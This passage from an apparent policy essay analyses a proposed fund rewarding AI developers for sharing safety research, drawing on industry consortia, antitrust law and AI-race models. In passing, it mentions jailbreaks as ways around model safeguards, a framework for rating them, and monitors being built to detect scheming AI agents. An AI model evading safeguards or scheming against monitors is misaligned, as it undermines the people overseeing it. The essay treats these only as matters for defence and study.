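All of this depended on continuous measurement, which cost each plant between 140,000 and 193,000 kronor a year and made up about a fifth of the scheme's total cost. Measurement also let plants see their emissions and adjust their combustion to lower them, which produced about a third of the reductions at little or no cost.

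A refund weakens the incentive slightly, because each company gets back part of its own charge. If *t* is the charge per kilogram and *s* is the company's share of the group's output, it will keep cutting emissions until the cost of removing another kilogram reaches

$$t(1-s)$$

No owner in Sweden ever produced more than 12 percent of the energy, so every owner faced at least 88 percent of the full charge. Five AI developers of equal size would each face 80 percent, so their small number would be a minor problem for such a scheme. A more serious problem is that safety research has no standard unit of measurement, whereas nitrogen oxides can be measured in kilograms.

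### Fixed dues and matching money

SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, is the closest of these cases to a fund with a donor. Fourteen companies founded it in 1987 to improve chip manufacturing while they were losing ground to Japanese competitors. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year, and the US government matched the payments up to $100 million. Members also lent about 220 of the 400 technical employees.

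The consortium initially tried to keep its results from non-members. Manufacturers that developed equipment with its help couldn't sell that equipment to outsiders for a year, and members had exclusive licenses to its other findings for two years. Non-members and the equipment manufacturers objected strongly, and the consortium suspended the ban on outside sales in late 1991. It later dropped the exclusive licenses. Members kept the right to buy new equipment six to nine months early.

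Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested whether SEMATECH committed companies to research they would otherwise have left to others, which should have raised total research spending, or saved them from duplicating each other's research, which should have lowered it. They compared members with other American chipmakers and found that membership reduced research spending by about 1.4 percent of sales, or $300 million a year across the members, even after counting the dues.

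This estimate shows roughly what a payment was worth. In Irwin and Klenow's model, all 14 members are the same size, the government matches their payments, and a dollar of SEMATECH research replaces *θ* dollars of each member's own research spending. If each member pays 1 percent of its sales, the consortium's budget equals 28 percent of one member's sales. Each member then saves 28*θ* percent of its sales, minus the 1 percent it paid. A net saving of 1.4 percent implies that *θ* is about 0.086.

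Each dollar a member paid, once the government matched it, therefore saved that member only about 17 cents. But when all 14 members paid, each saved $2.40 per dollar it paid. No member would have paid voluntarily if it could have kept its access without paying, so dues had to be a condition of membership. Without the government's match, each would have saved about $1.20 per dollar, so the consortium might have been barely worthwhile on its own. In 1994 it announced that it would stop relying on the government subsidy after fiscal year 1997.

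The estimate is uncertain because the data covered 71 companies but only six of SEMATECH's 14 founders, and the companies had chosen whether to join. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a 2003 National Academies report, calls the effect small and only marginally significant. That seems to understate its statistical significance, since the main estimates were roughly three standard errors from zero, but the small number of members in the data is a good reason for caution.

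If the estimate is right, the US government contributed nearly $100 million a year and the companies spent less on research than they otherwise would have. That can be efficient if they learn the same things at lower cost. But a charity that donates to an AI safety fund because it wants more safety research could end up paying for work the developers would have done anyway.

SEMATECH also had trouble keeping its members. Three had left by early 1993, and all three complained that it had moved from developing manufacturing processes toward giving cash to equipment companies. Small companies objected to the dues, which had a $1 million minimum. A company with $20 million in sales would have paid 5 percent of its revenue, while one with $5 billion would have paid 0.3 percent. Intel, by contrast, was paying about $17 million a year and believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million.

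### Membership without enforcement

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program pooled effort and reputation instead of money. The industry's main American trade association launched it in 1989, after the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails.

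All members of the association had to adopt the program's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce pollution but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel members that persistently broke the rules, but it expelled none in the program's first decade.

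In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether this worked, using the reports American factories must file on their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then compared each facility's emissions with what its size and type of production would predict, because a large pesticide factory will usually pollute more than a small paint factory even if its managers are more careful.

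King and Lenox found no sign that members improved faster than non-members, and in some comparisons members improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant with controls for fixed differences between companies, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Companies that polluted more than others of their type were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have protected these companies from criticism by making it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones.

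The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members cut emissions faster after 1990 than they had before, while members continued at about their previous pace. The program may have helped by directing public attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling was more positive about the program. It cited research that credited the program's success to peer pressure from executives of leading companies, who pushed others to follow the codes. King and Lenox's data don't support that account for the years they studied, though the codes were meant to improve more than emissions.

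The program later became stricter. By 2002 it had a new management system and a mandatory security program with outside verification, according to an industry representative quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox's results don't cover this later version. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that effective programs tend to have outside pressure on members, impartial checks and a way to change the rules. An association of AI developers may struggle to pressure its own members, because antitrust law can limit the penalties competitors impose on one another.

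### Peer review backed by an insurer and a regulator

American nuclear utilities faced a similar problem after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when one company's accident threatened the future of all of them. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its members pay dues based on how many nuclear sites and reactors they have, and these dues supply most of its budget of about $110 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026). Members also lend it staff, and INPO expected about 650 people from the industry to take short assignments in 2025.

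The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reviews each plant about every two years and grades it from 1 (best) to 5. When the Deepwater Horizon commission studied INPO, its president revealed every plant's grade once a year to the chief executives of all 26 utilities, in a private room. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why immediately.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers damage at the plants, also charges lower premiums to plants with top grades. In 2011 it required utilities to be active members of INPO or to show that they had equivalent oversight, and no member had ever left. The discounts reward safety without needing a donor. The insurer belongs to its customers, so higher premiums from careless utilities can fund discounts for careful ones, and fewer accidents leave more money for everyone.

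GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) noted that INPO "has no legal authority over the nuclear utilities". The regulator has that authority. In December 1984, INPO inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. Further inspections and letters did not fix the problems. The regulator eventually ordered the plant to shut down, an INPO panel condemned the utility's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the first warnings.

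Members also have to share information about equipment failures and other incidents. INPO analyzes the reports and sends members the lessons, and they must act on the recommendations in its two most serious types of alert. When its reviewers next visit a plant, they check whether the changes worked. This deals with both problems described earlier: getting companies to produce safety information and getting them to use it.

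INPO keeps its plant reviews confidential because it believes utilities would be less candid if the public could read them. But confidentiality can also keep safety warnings from the public. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the regulator decided against issuing a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

The industry's safety record improved under this system. The Deepwater Horizon commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold reduction in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. However, all American nuclear utilities belong to INPO, so researchers can't compare them with non-members, and the government was inspecting the same plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. The evidence that INPO itself made plants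 safer is therefore less direct than King and Lenox's evidence that Responsible Care made little difference.

### What the lasting arrangements have in common

The five cases differ in ways that matter for a reward fund:

| Arrangement | Can a company avoid paying or joining? | Outside money | Basis for payments | Who checks or enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm levies | No, with few exceptions | No | Sales | Government |
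| SEMATECH | Yes, by staying out | About half the budget | Chip sales | The consortium |
| Swedish charge | No | No | Measured emissions | Government |
| Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | Yes, by leaving the association | No | No pooled fund | Companies assess themselves |
| INPO | In theory, but it could lose its insurance | No | Number of sites and reactors | Peers, insurer and regulator |

Only SEMATECH relied on outside money. The others that collected money needed no donor because companies couldn't easily avoid paying, as with the compulsory levy in the model. All four also based payments on something easy to count, so none had to judge the value of a company's research before deciding what that company owed.

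Three of the cases had enforcement from outside the group, which seems to matter more than how strict the written rules are. Responsible Care could expel members but didn't. INPO could do little to a stubborn utility by itself, but the insurer could raise the utility's costs and the regulator could close its plant. King and Lenox point out that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, so enforcement may not explain the whole difference between the two programs.

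An industry program that requires little of its members can last for a long time without succeeding, because they have little reason to leave. Responsible Care was operating in 53 countries by 2011, although King and Lenox had found no benefit from membership in its early years.

Failed arrangements are also harder to find. The Deepwater Horizon commission describes two, but both became known because they ended in disaster, and a fund that ran out of money would have attracted much less attention. In 2004 the US financial regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program, which it abandoned as "fundamentally flawed" during the 2008 financial crisis. Electric utilities avoided regulation of toxic coal ash by adopting a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee released more than a billion gallons of ash.

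It is risky to infer what works from only the funds that survived. If 100 research consortia had received matching money and 90 had collapsed, looking only at the remaining ten would still suggest that matching money works. A better test would be to list every fund when it was founded, record its rules, and then track which ones lasted and achieved something.

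## What do frontier developers already fund and share together?

AI developers have a short record of pooling money and knowledge. They have paid for outsiders' research, exchanged warnings about attacks and tested each other's models. But none of their best-known arrangements pays a developer for sharing its safety research, as the reward fund would.

| Arrangement | Who pays or does the work | Who gets the money or information | Who can be excluded |
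|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed reward fund | Funders and a donor | Developers that share research | Developers that share none |
| AI Safety Fund (2023) | Four developers and several philanthropists | Outside researchers | Nobody, once results are public |
| Forum information-sharing agreement (2025) | Forum members | Forum members | Non-members |
| OpenAI–Anthropic tests (2025) | The two companies | Each other, and readers of the findings | Nobody, once findings are public |
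| White House accord (September 2026) | Each company, for its own controls | No money or research changes hands | – |
| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Signatories that publish findings | Everyone | Nobody |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Probably mostly developers | Undecided | Undecided |

### Grants to outside researchers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with philanthropists including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. It has raised more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, while the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives $12 million. The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over the fund.

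The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and a round in late 2025 gave more than $5.2 million to 11. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names the 11, none of which is a frontier developer. They include the California Institute of Technology, the University of Toronto and Apollo Research, a safety organization that is building monitors to detect scheming by AI agents.

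A company that pays in therefore gets nothing back except the use of the research, which its rivals can use too. In the linear game, its payment counts as an ordinary contribution to the public good, made in money instead of research. This creates a temptation to let others pay, which is first-order free riding, and there may already be a mild case of it. Amazon and Meta belong to the Forum but aren't on the list of the fund's supporters, possibly just because they joined after the four founders. They can benefit from the research whether or not they paid. For example, one grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures whether a model can help troubleshoot experiments with viruses, and the test is available to safety teams, regulators and academics.

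The second round attracted more than 100 proposals, and roughly nine out of ten got no money. Some presumably didn't deserve funding, but a donor who just wants more safety research could fund the best of the rejected proposals instead of matching payments between wealthy companies. The case for a reward fund has to rest on things outsiders can't supply, such as reports of accidents inside a company or tests of models it hasn't released.

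The sums are also small. If the four companies had supplied all $12 million of the AI Safety Fund, they would have paid an average of $3 million each over more than two years. SEMATECH's largest members paid up to $15 million each in a single year. The Forum's revenue was $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in 2025, compared with the nuclear industry's budget of about $110 million a year for INPO. The technology companies whose leaders visited the White House in September 2026 are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Even $100 billion would be more than 8,000 times the size of the AI Safety Fund.

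The reward fund's own requirements give a better sense of scale than data center spending, most of which has nothing to do with safety. In the earlier example with $10 million payments, the fund needs $15 million of outside money per funder in each round, or $75 million for five funders. The AI Safety Fund has raised less in total since 2023 than the reward fund would need for one company in one round.

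### Warnings that only members see

The Forum's information-sharing agreement is closer to a club good. Since March 2025, its members have had an agreed way to tell each other about three kinds of problem:

- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards)
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break into a developer's systems
- worrying capabilities, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

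Press reports in 2026 described another use for the agreement, against outsiders who try to copy members' models. Preventing this copying protects a company's revenue as well as the public, so members have a commercial reason to take part that they lack for much other safety work.

To join the Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and has "clear intentions to contribute". Of all the rules in these arrangements, that last criterion is the closest to the reward fund's central rule. But an intention is easier to show than a contribution, and a data-sharing club works only if access depends on supplying data. Felstead describes the Forum's exchange as voluntary, and it isn't clear from the public details whether a member that shares nothing would lose access.

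In March 2025 the Forum also proposed three levels of disclosure for tests of biological risk, with some results made public, some shared only with trusted experts, and some kept private. The reason for the limits is safety rather than money, since a detailed account of what a model can do with a virus might aid misuse. A reward fund that paid only for public releases would encourage developers to publish material that should be restricted. To avoid this, the fund would need to accept confidential contributions too, which are harder to check.

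Other work by the Frontier Model Forum is open to everyone. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a way to score jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how broad that capability is, and how easy they are to find and use. Security experts from member companies developed the framework, and the Forum is taking public comments until December 21, 2026. Nobody paid these companies to share their expertise. They may not have needed payment, because a common scale helps each of them decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and it is of little use if only one company uses it.

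### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in August 2025, and neither paid the other. Each company ran its internal tests on the other's models at its own expense and received an outside check on its own models in return.

A swap between two companies is hard to free ride on because if one stops testing, the other can stop too. The same logic sustained rewards between pairs of players in the Boston experiment. But the two companies also published their findings, so every other developer could learn from them without testing anything. If all five developers in the earlier examples tested each other, each would have to test four rivals, making 20 sets of tests in each round. A reward fund could help pay for the extra work.

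The exercise covered only models that were already public, which Felstead regards as a possible shortcoming. A problem found at that stage has already reached users. Testing unreleased models would catch problems sooner, but it would also show a competitor what the developer plans to release and perhaps when.

### A standards body paid for by the industry

A larger pool of money may be coming. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body similar to FINRA, the organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The body would test frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Hassabis wrote that the money would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry" to pay for technical staff and computing power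 (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were holding talks before Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. By late September they had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the companies had first wanted federal oversight but decided to go ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump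 administration.

Companies would pay to be tested and audited through the Authority, whereas a reward fund would have them pay for one another's research. But shared tests are also a public good, and a reward fund is meant to encourage contributions such as incident reports. An organization that already certified auditors and collected these reports would be well suited to run a reward fund.

It is still unclear how the authority will deal with companies that don't pay. Most American brokers that deal with the public have to join FINRA by law, so they can't avoid its fees. A purely voluntary authority would be more like INPO without the insurer and regulator that back it. The authority's founders could refuse to certify a company that didn't join, but this would matter only if customers, insurers or governments cared about the certificate.

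### Promises made at the White House and in Paris

The accord of September 29, 2026 includes companies that the other arrangements lack. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. They agreed that developers should have strong internal controls run by a dedicated team, hire an external auditor to check those controls, and set up a board committee to oversee the work. Some of the companies were already doing much of this. Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the accord (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

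The voluntary White House AI safety accord doesn't create a fund or commit companies to sharing research. Its only joint activity is regular meetings where company representatives will work out "standards and best practices", according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. The accord is more about adopting safety measures than inventing them. External auditors would improve on the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, whose members originally graded themselves, but a company that ignores its auditor's report risks only embarrassment.

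On November 9, 2026, nine governments and nine companies made a more relevant promise. They signed a declaration in Paris agreeing to publish the non-sensitive results of their safety evaluations in a standard format. They also agreed to create a public repository, which could hold testing methods, benchmarks and stress test results, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). This material is close to the reward fund's definition of shared safety research, and a standard format would make it easier to see who has contributed what.

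The repository has a simple free-rider problem because signatories do the work and anyone can read the results. The declaration mentions that "clear incentives" can encourage companies to prioritize safety, but it doesn't specify any incentives, set a deadline or define "non-sensitive", so a signatory that wanted to contribute little could classify most of its findings as sensitive. Google, Meta and xAI didn't sign.

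Who takes part changes considerably from one arrangement to the next:

| Developer | Frontier Model Forum member | Paid into the AI Safety Fund | Signed the White House accord | Signed the Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
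| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No | No | Yes |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in all four columns of the table. A company may be absent because it wasn't invited or objects to the terms, so absence doesn't prove free riding. But the table makes it hard to say who the *n* developers in the model would be. The companies most willing to join a reward fund are probably those that already share the most, and paying them for research they would have released anyway would achieve little. The fund would do more good if it attracted Meta or xAI.

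### Would antitrust law allow it?

Any such fund would be an agreement between competitors, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output without considering the reasons for them. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

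Felstead thinks that joint testing, incident reports and jointly built models are unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most such projects under the rule of reason. An agreement to pause development is much riskier because it limits output. So is an arrangement in which all developers must pause when a common auditor finds a dangerous capability in one company's model. Developers are safe if they pause because a law requires it. The Standards Authority may therefore have lost some legal protection when it lost its government backing, at least if its founders want it to be able to delay a release.

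A reward fund should be on the safer side of this line, since its members would agree to share more research rather than to sell less. The rule that a promise to slow down doesn't count as a contribution has a legal advantage as well as a practical one, because rewarding companies for delaying their models would mean paying them to limit output.

Companies may still hesitate even if they expect to win in court. Investigations are expensive, the government, rivals and customers can all sue, and a company that loses to a rival or customer can owe three times the damage it caused. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 reduces these risks for joint research projects that notify the authorities. It requires courts to judge these projects under the rule of reason and lets members limit damages to the actual loss.

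Felstead expects the act to cover jointly designed safety tests and exchanges of technical benchmarks. It guarantees the rule of reason to companies making or carrying out a contract, so a reward fund with written rules would have a stronger claim to that protection than an informal understanding. The act doesn't protect exchanges of information about costs, prices or sales beyond what a project reasonably needs. This could be a problem if the fund based rewards on what each company had spent on its research, but an independent administrator could collect those figures without showing them to the other members.

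Felstead also discusses several ways to create a safe harbor, meaning a category of conduct that companies know to be lawful in advance:

- **A new law.** The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies from antitrust liability when they exchanged information about cyber threats. A draft by the Law Reform Institute would do the same for the risks of frontier models. That would cover a warning about biological weapons, for instance, which is not a cyber threat.
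- **New guidelines.** Until December 2024, federal guidelines presumed that a collaboration was lawful if its members had at most 20 percent of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for theirs. A fund that included most of the leading developers would fail the market-share test and could easily fail the other.
- **A business review letter.** Developers could describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask how it would respond. This requires no new law or guidelines.

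Guidelines and letters have a weakness that legislation doesn't. They can't stop private lawsuits, and the next administration can change its enforcement priorities.

Developers disagree about how much government help they need to coordinate on safety. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law permits. In September 2026, Amodei went further and asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation through a standards body or antitrust waivers. Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said he didn't expect to need a waiver. He pointed out that airlines can already exchange sensitive safety information (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

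Amodei and Lehane could both be right, because they had partly different kinds of cooperation in mind. Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down, which carries the greatest legal risk. Lehane's example was about exchanging information, which is all a reward fund would require. On this reading, developers could start a fund under existing law, preferably with a business review letter. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 to give AI developers antitrust exemptions for safety work, but the Senate majority leader, John Thune, warned in September that passing anything soon would be difficult.

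### Smaller companies and the charge of a cartel

Smaller developers worry instead that the largest companies will use safety to write rules that suit themselves. In August 2026 the big developers agreed on a voluntary framework that lets the government review their frontier models. The administration did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), and smaller labs were unhappy about that. The following month Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the leading companies' plans "a cartel by another name." Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies requesting regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from competition.

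The criticism has some merit even if the companies' fears about safety are sincere, because a rule that reduces a real danger can still cost a small company far more, relative to its size, than a large one. SEMATECH's minimum dues of $1 million put this kind of disproportionate cost on small chipmakers. But Gomez objects to who writes the rules, not to having rules, and Cohere signed the Paris Declaration two months later.

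The charge would be hardest for a reward fund to answer if members limited the fund to companies that can build frontier models, as the Forum limits its membership. A small developer could then produce excellent safety research and get no reward, while its larger rivals received rewards partly funded by a donor. Rewards in kind, such as threat data, would be more contentious than cash, because withholding the data from outsiders would give customers another reason to choose a member's products.

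Letting any developer qualify by sharing useful research would make free riding on the fund worse under the original rules. A multiplier of 6 would keep five large developers paying, but if Cohere and Mistral also shared research and drew rewards, the number of contributors would rise to seven, above the multiplier, and every funder would do better to stop paying. Rewarding only developers that pay in would remove that problem, but a fixed payment of $10 million would shut out many of the small companies that the open rules were meant to admit. Payments in proportion to revenue would be easier for them to afford, but their rewards would have to be in proportion too, or a small company could pay in very little and collect the same reward as Google.

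## Does the model fit a few large rivals?

Frontier developers such as Google and Cohere differ greatly from the players in Sasaki and Uchida's model, who are countless identical strangers that meet once and copy whoever earns more. The developers are few and unequal, know each other, and compete for the same customers. Repeated contact makes a reward fund easier to sustain, and a very large member may even pay for it alone. Rivalry makes the fund harder to sustain, because a company that pays into it is giving money to its competitors.

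### Few companies that meet every year

Sasaki and Uchida chose to study strangers because they wanted to know whether cooperation could arise among people who have no standing with one another and can't build a consensus. AI developers, however, can talk, and they respond to each other quickly. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that in September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. These promises were about oversight, not payments, but members of a fund could behave in the same way, with each paying this year only if the others paid last year.

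The larger the group, the more patient its members have to be. In the earlier example with a multiplier of 2.5, where one missed payment ends the fund for good, each of five members keeps paying if it values a dollar of next year's profit at more than 50 cents today. The threshold is 25 cents with three members and 60 cents with ten. It never passes 67 cents, however large the group, so repeated dealings among the members matter more than how few they are.

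Small groups have fewer accidental missed payments. If each member misses a payment by mistake one year in fifty, a group of five will have a missed payment about once a decade, while a group of fifty will have one in most years. If the rule were to end the fund forever after any missed payment, the larger group would soon lose its fund. Even five companies would do better to let a member pay late, with a surcharge, before ending the fund.

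All of this depends on the race continuing into the next year. A company that values a dollar next year at 95 cents today will stop paying into the five-member fund if it thinks the race has more than a 47 percent chance of ending within the year. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds a related limit on agreements to slow down. A credible threat of racing can hold two companies to permanent restraint only if both would earn more from restraint than from racing forever.

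Companies can also plan, whereas players who copy success don't see a collapse coming, but foresight alone doesn't save the fund. In the five-developer example, the first company can predict that a third company will share research without paying. It still gains 0.05 in every round until that happens and loses only 0.033 in the round when it does, so it may as well start the fund and leave later. The third company can predict that its free riding will make the fund collapse, but it will avoid free riding only if the fund's future is worth more to it than this year's saving.

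### When one developer is much larger

Olson argued that in a small group of unequal members, the largest may provide the public good by itself, because its share of the benefit covers the whole cost. The smaller members then benefit without contributing, which he called the exploitation of the great by the small.

In the linear game, a developer gains from contributing without a reward when its share of the total benefit exceeds 1/*r*, where *r* is the public-good multiplier. If *r* is 3, a company that receives 40 percent of the benefit gets back $1.20 for every dollar it spends on shared research, while one that receives 10 percent gets back only 30 cents. A company with most of the industry's customers, and most to lose from a disaster, could have a share above the threshold. It would continue its research when the reward fund collapsed, so contributions to shared research would no longer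 return to zero in each cycle.

Under the original rules, size doesn't affect the decision to pay into the fund, because every contributor gets an equal share of the payout. It would matter if the fund divided the payout in proportion to size. Suppose the shares are 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 percent, and the multiplier is 2.5. The largest developer then gets back $1.25 for every dollar it pays in, so it would keep paying even if nobody else did. If it paid $50 million, the fund would pay out $125 million. The largest developer would receive $62.5 million and each of the smallest $12.5 million, enough to cover $10 million of research. The fund would last and all five would share research, even with four of them free riding on the fund.

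However, the donor would get a poor bargain. It would pay $75 million for research that cost the five companies $50 million, and half of the payout would go to the company that needed it least. A fund on these terms would also give Gomez, who called the leading companies' plans a cartel, a much better argument.

### What rivalry does to the fund

So far each developer has cared only about its own profit. A company competing for the same customers, engineers and investors may also lose when a rival gains. The models of reward funds leave this out, so what follows is an extension of Sasaki and Uchida's payoffs that they don't make themselves. Let a developer count each dollar that a rival gains as a loss of *θ* dollars to itself. (This *θ* is unrelated to the one in the SEMATECH estimate.)

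A payment of *c'* adds *r'c'* to the payout. The company that made it gets back *r'c'/m*, and so does each of the other *m* − 1 contributors. After subtracting what it loses from their gains, the company is better off paying if

$$\frac{r'c'}{m} - \theta(m-1)\frac{r'c'}{m} > c'$$

which rearranges to

$$r' > \frac{m}{1-\theta(m-1)}$$

With *θ* at zero, this is the earlier erosion condition. Even mild rivalry raises the bar considerably as the group grows:

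| Contributors | Multiplier needed, no rivalry | *θ* = 0.1 | *θ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.3 | 25 |

At a *θ* of 0.25, no multiplier is high enough to keep five contributors paying. *θ* has this value when five companies compete for a fixed prize, because each dollar one company gains takes 25 cents from each of the other four. A payout that raised all five equally would then leave each where it began. Gan assumes that half of the industry's final value is a prize for the winner. If half of each company's gain also came at its rivals' expense, *θ* would be 0.125 and the multiplier would have to exceed 10.

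Rivalry hardly affects the start of the fund. The first company to share research and pay in collects the whole payout, so its payment helps no competitor. Rivalry does make free riding more attractive. When the third developer in the earlier example shares research without paying, it gains 0.067 and takes 0.083 from each of the two funders. With a *θ* of 0.1, their losses are worth another 0.017 to it.

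Rivalry also undermines the agreement to keep paying each year. With five members and a *θ* of 0.1, a company has to value next year's dollar at 70 cents or more for the agreement to hold, instead of 50. With a *θ* of 0.2, the threshold is 90 cents, so a 10 percent chance that the race will end within the year could be enough to break the agreement.

The rules matter more here than the size of the multiplier. If the fund rewards only those who pay, each member receives *r'c'* whether or not the others pay. Paying in then gives nothing to a competitor, so *θ* doesn't affect the decision. Rivalry strengthens the compulsory levy, because a company that refuses to share research hands its levy to its rivals. The exchange of threat data is also fairly robust to rivalry. The fifth company to join gains $8 million and gives the others data worth $20 million, so it would join unless *θ* exceeded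 0.4. For the fourth company, the limit is 0.2.

The value of *θ* depends on what the rival gains. Ten million dollars makes almost no difference to a company that spends tens of billions on data centers, so *θ* may be close to zero for cash payments between the largest developers. It could be much higher for research that also improves capabilities. In the earlier linear example, a dollar of shared research is worth 60 cents each to its author and every rival. With a *θ* of 0.1, the net cost of sharing it rises from 40 cents to 64. But if the rival's gain is a lower chance of causing a disaster that would hurt everyone, *θ* is negative and the net cost falls below 40 cents.

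Rivalry can even disappear if labs share enough. Gan considers an ideal case in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can get ahead, so labs have no competitive reason to hurry, and they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Delayed publication or private research would bring back part of the race. A fund for safety research alone wouldn't produce this effect, because members would keep their most valuable capability findings to themselves.

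### Rewards and penalties in models of AI races

Game theorists have included rivalry in models of AI development from the start, though most of these models are about taking precautions rather than sharing research. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster. The enmity *e* plays much the same role as *θ*, and at *e* = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

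If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or full safety if that figure is above 1. With five teams, a *μ* of 2 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Halving enmity reduces it to 20 percent, and with only two teams it is zero even at full enmity.

Judging by the model, which does not include rewards, a fund could help or harm. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity. They also find that knowing everyone's capabilities usually increases the danger, because a leader who knows a rival is close skimps on safety to stay ahead. In the same example, full information raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 67 percent at maximum enmity, and from 20 to 45 percent at half that level. A fund should therefore reward safety findings without requiring members to reveal their progress on their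 next models.

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds rewards to a model of the race itself. Two developers work toward a prize far larger than anything they earn on the way. Each can take precautions, or skip them and move *s* times as fast. A developer that wins or ties without precautions has a probability *q* of a disaster that wipes out its own gains. If *s* is 1.5, caution is better for both developers once *q* exceeds 33 percent, but carelessness still tends to spread unless *q* exceeds 78 percent.

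A rewarder in this model is a cautious developer that speeds up other cautious developers by *u*, for example by lending them staff or sharing knowledge, and slows itself by *v*. In a population split evenly between the two types, rewarders do better than careless developers if

$$q > 1 - \frac{1+u-v}{3s}$$

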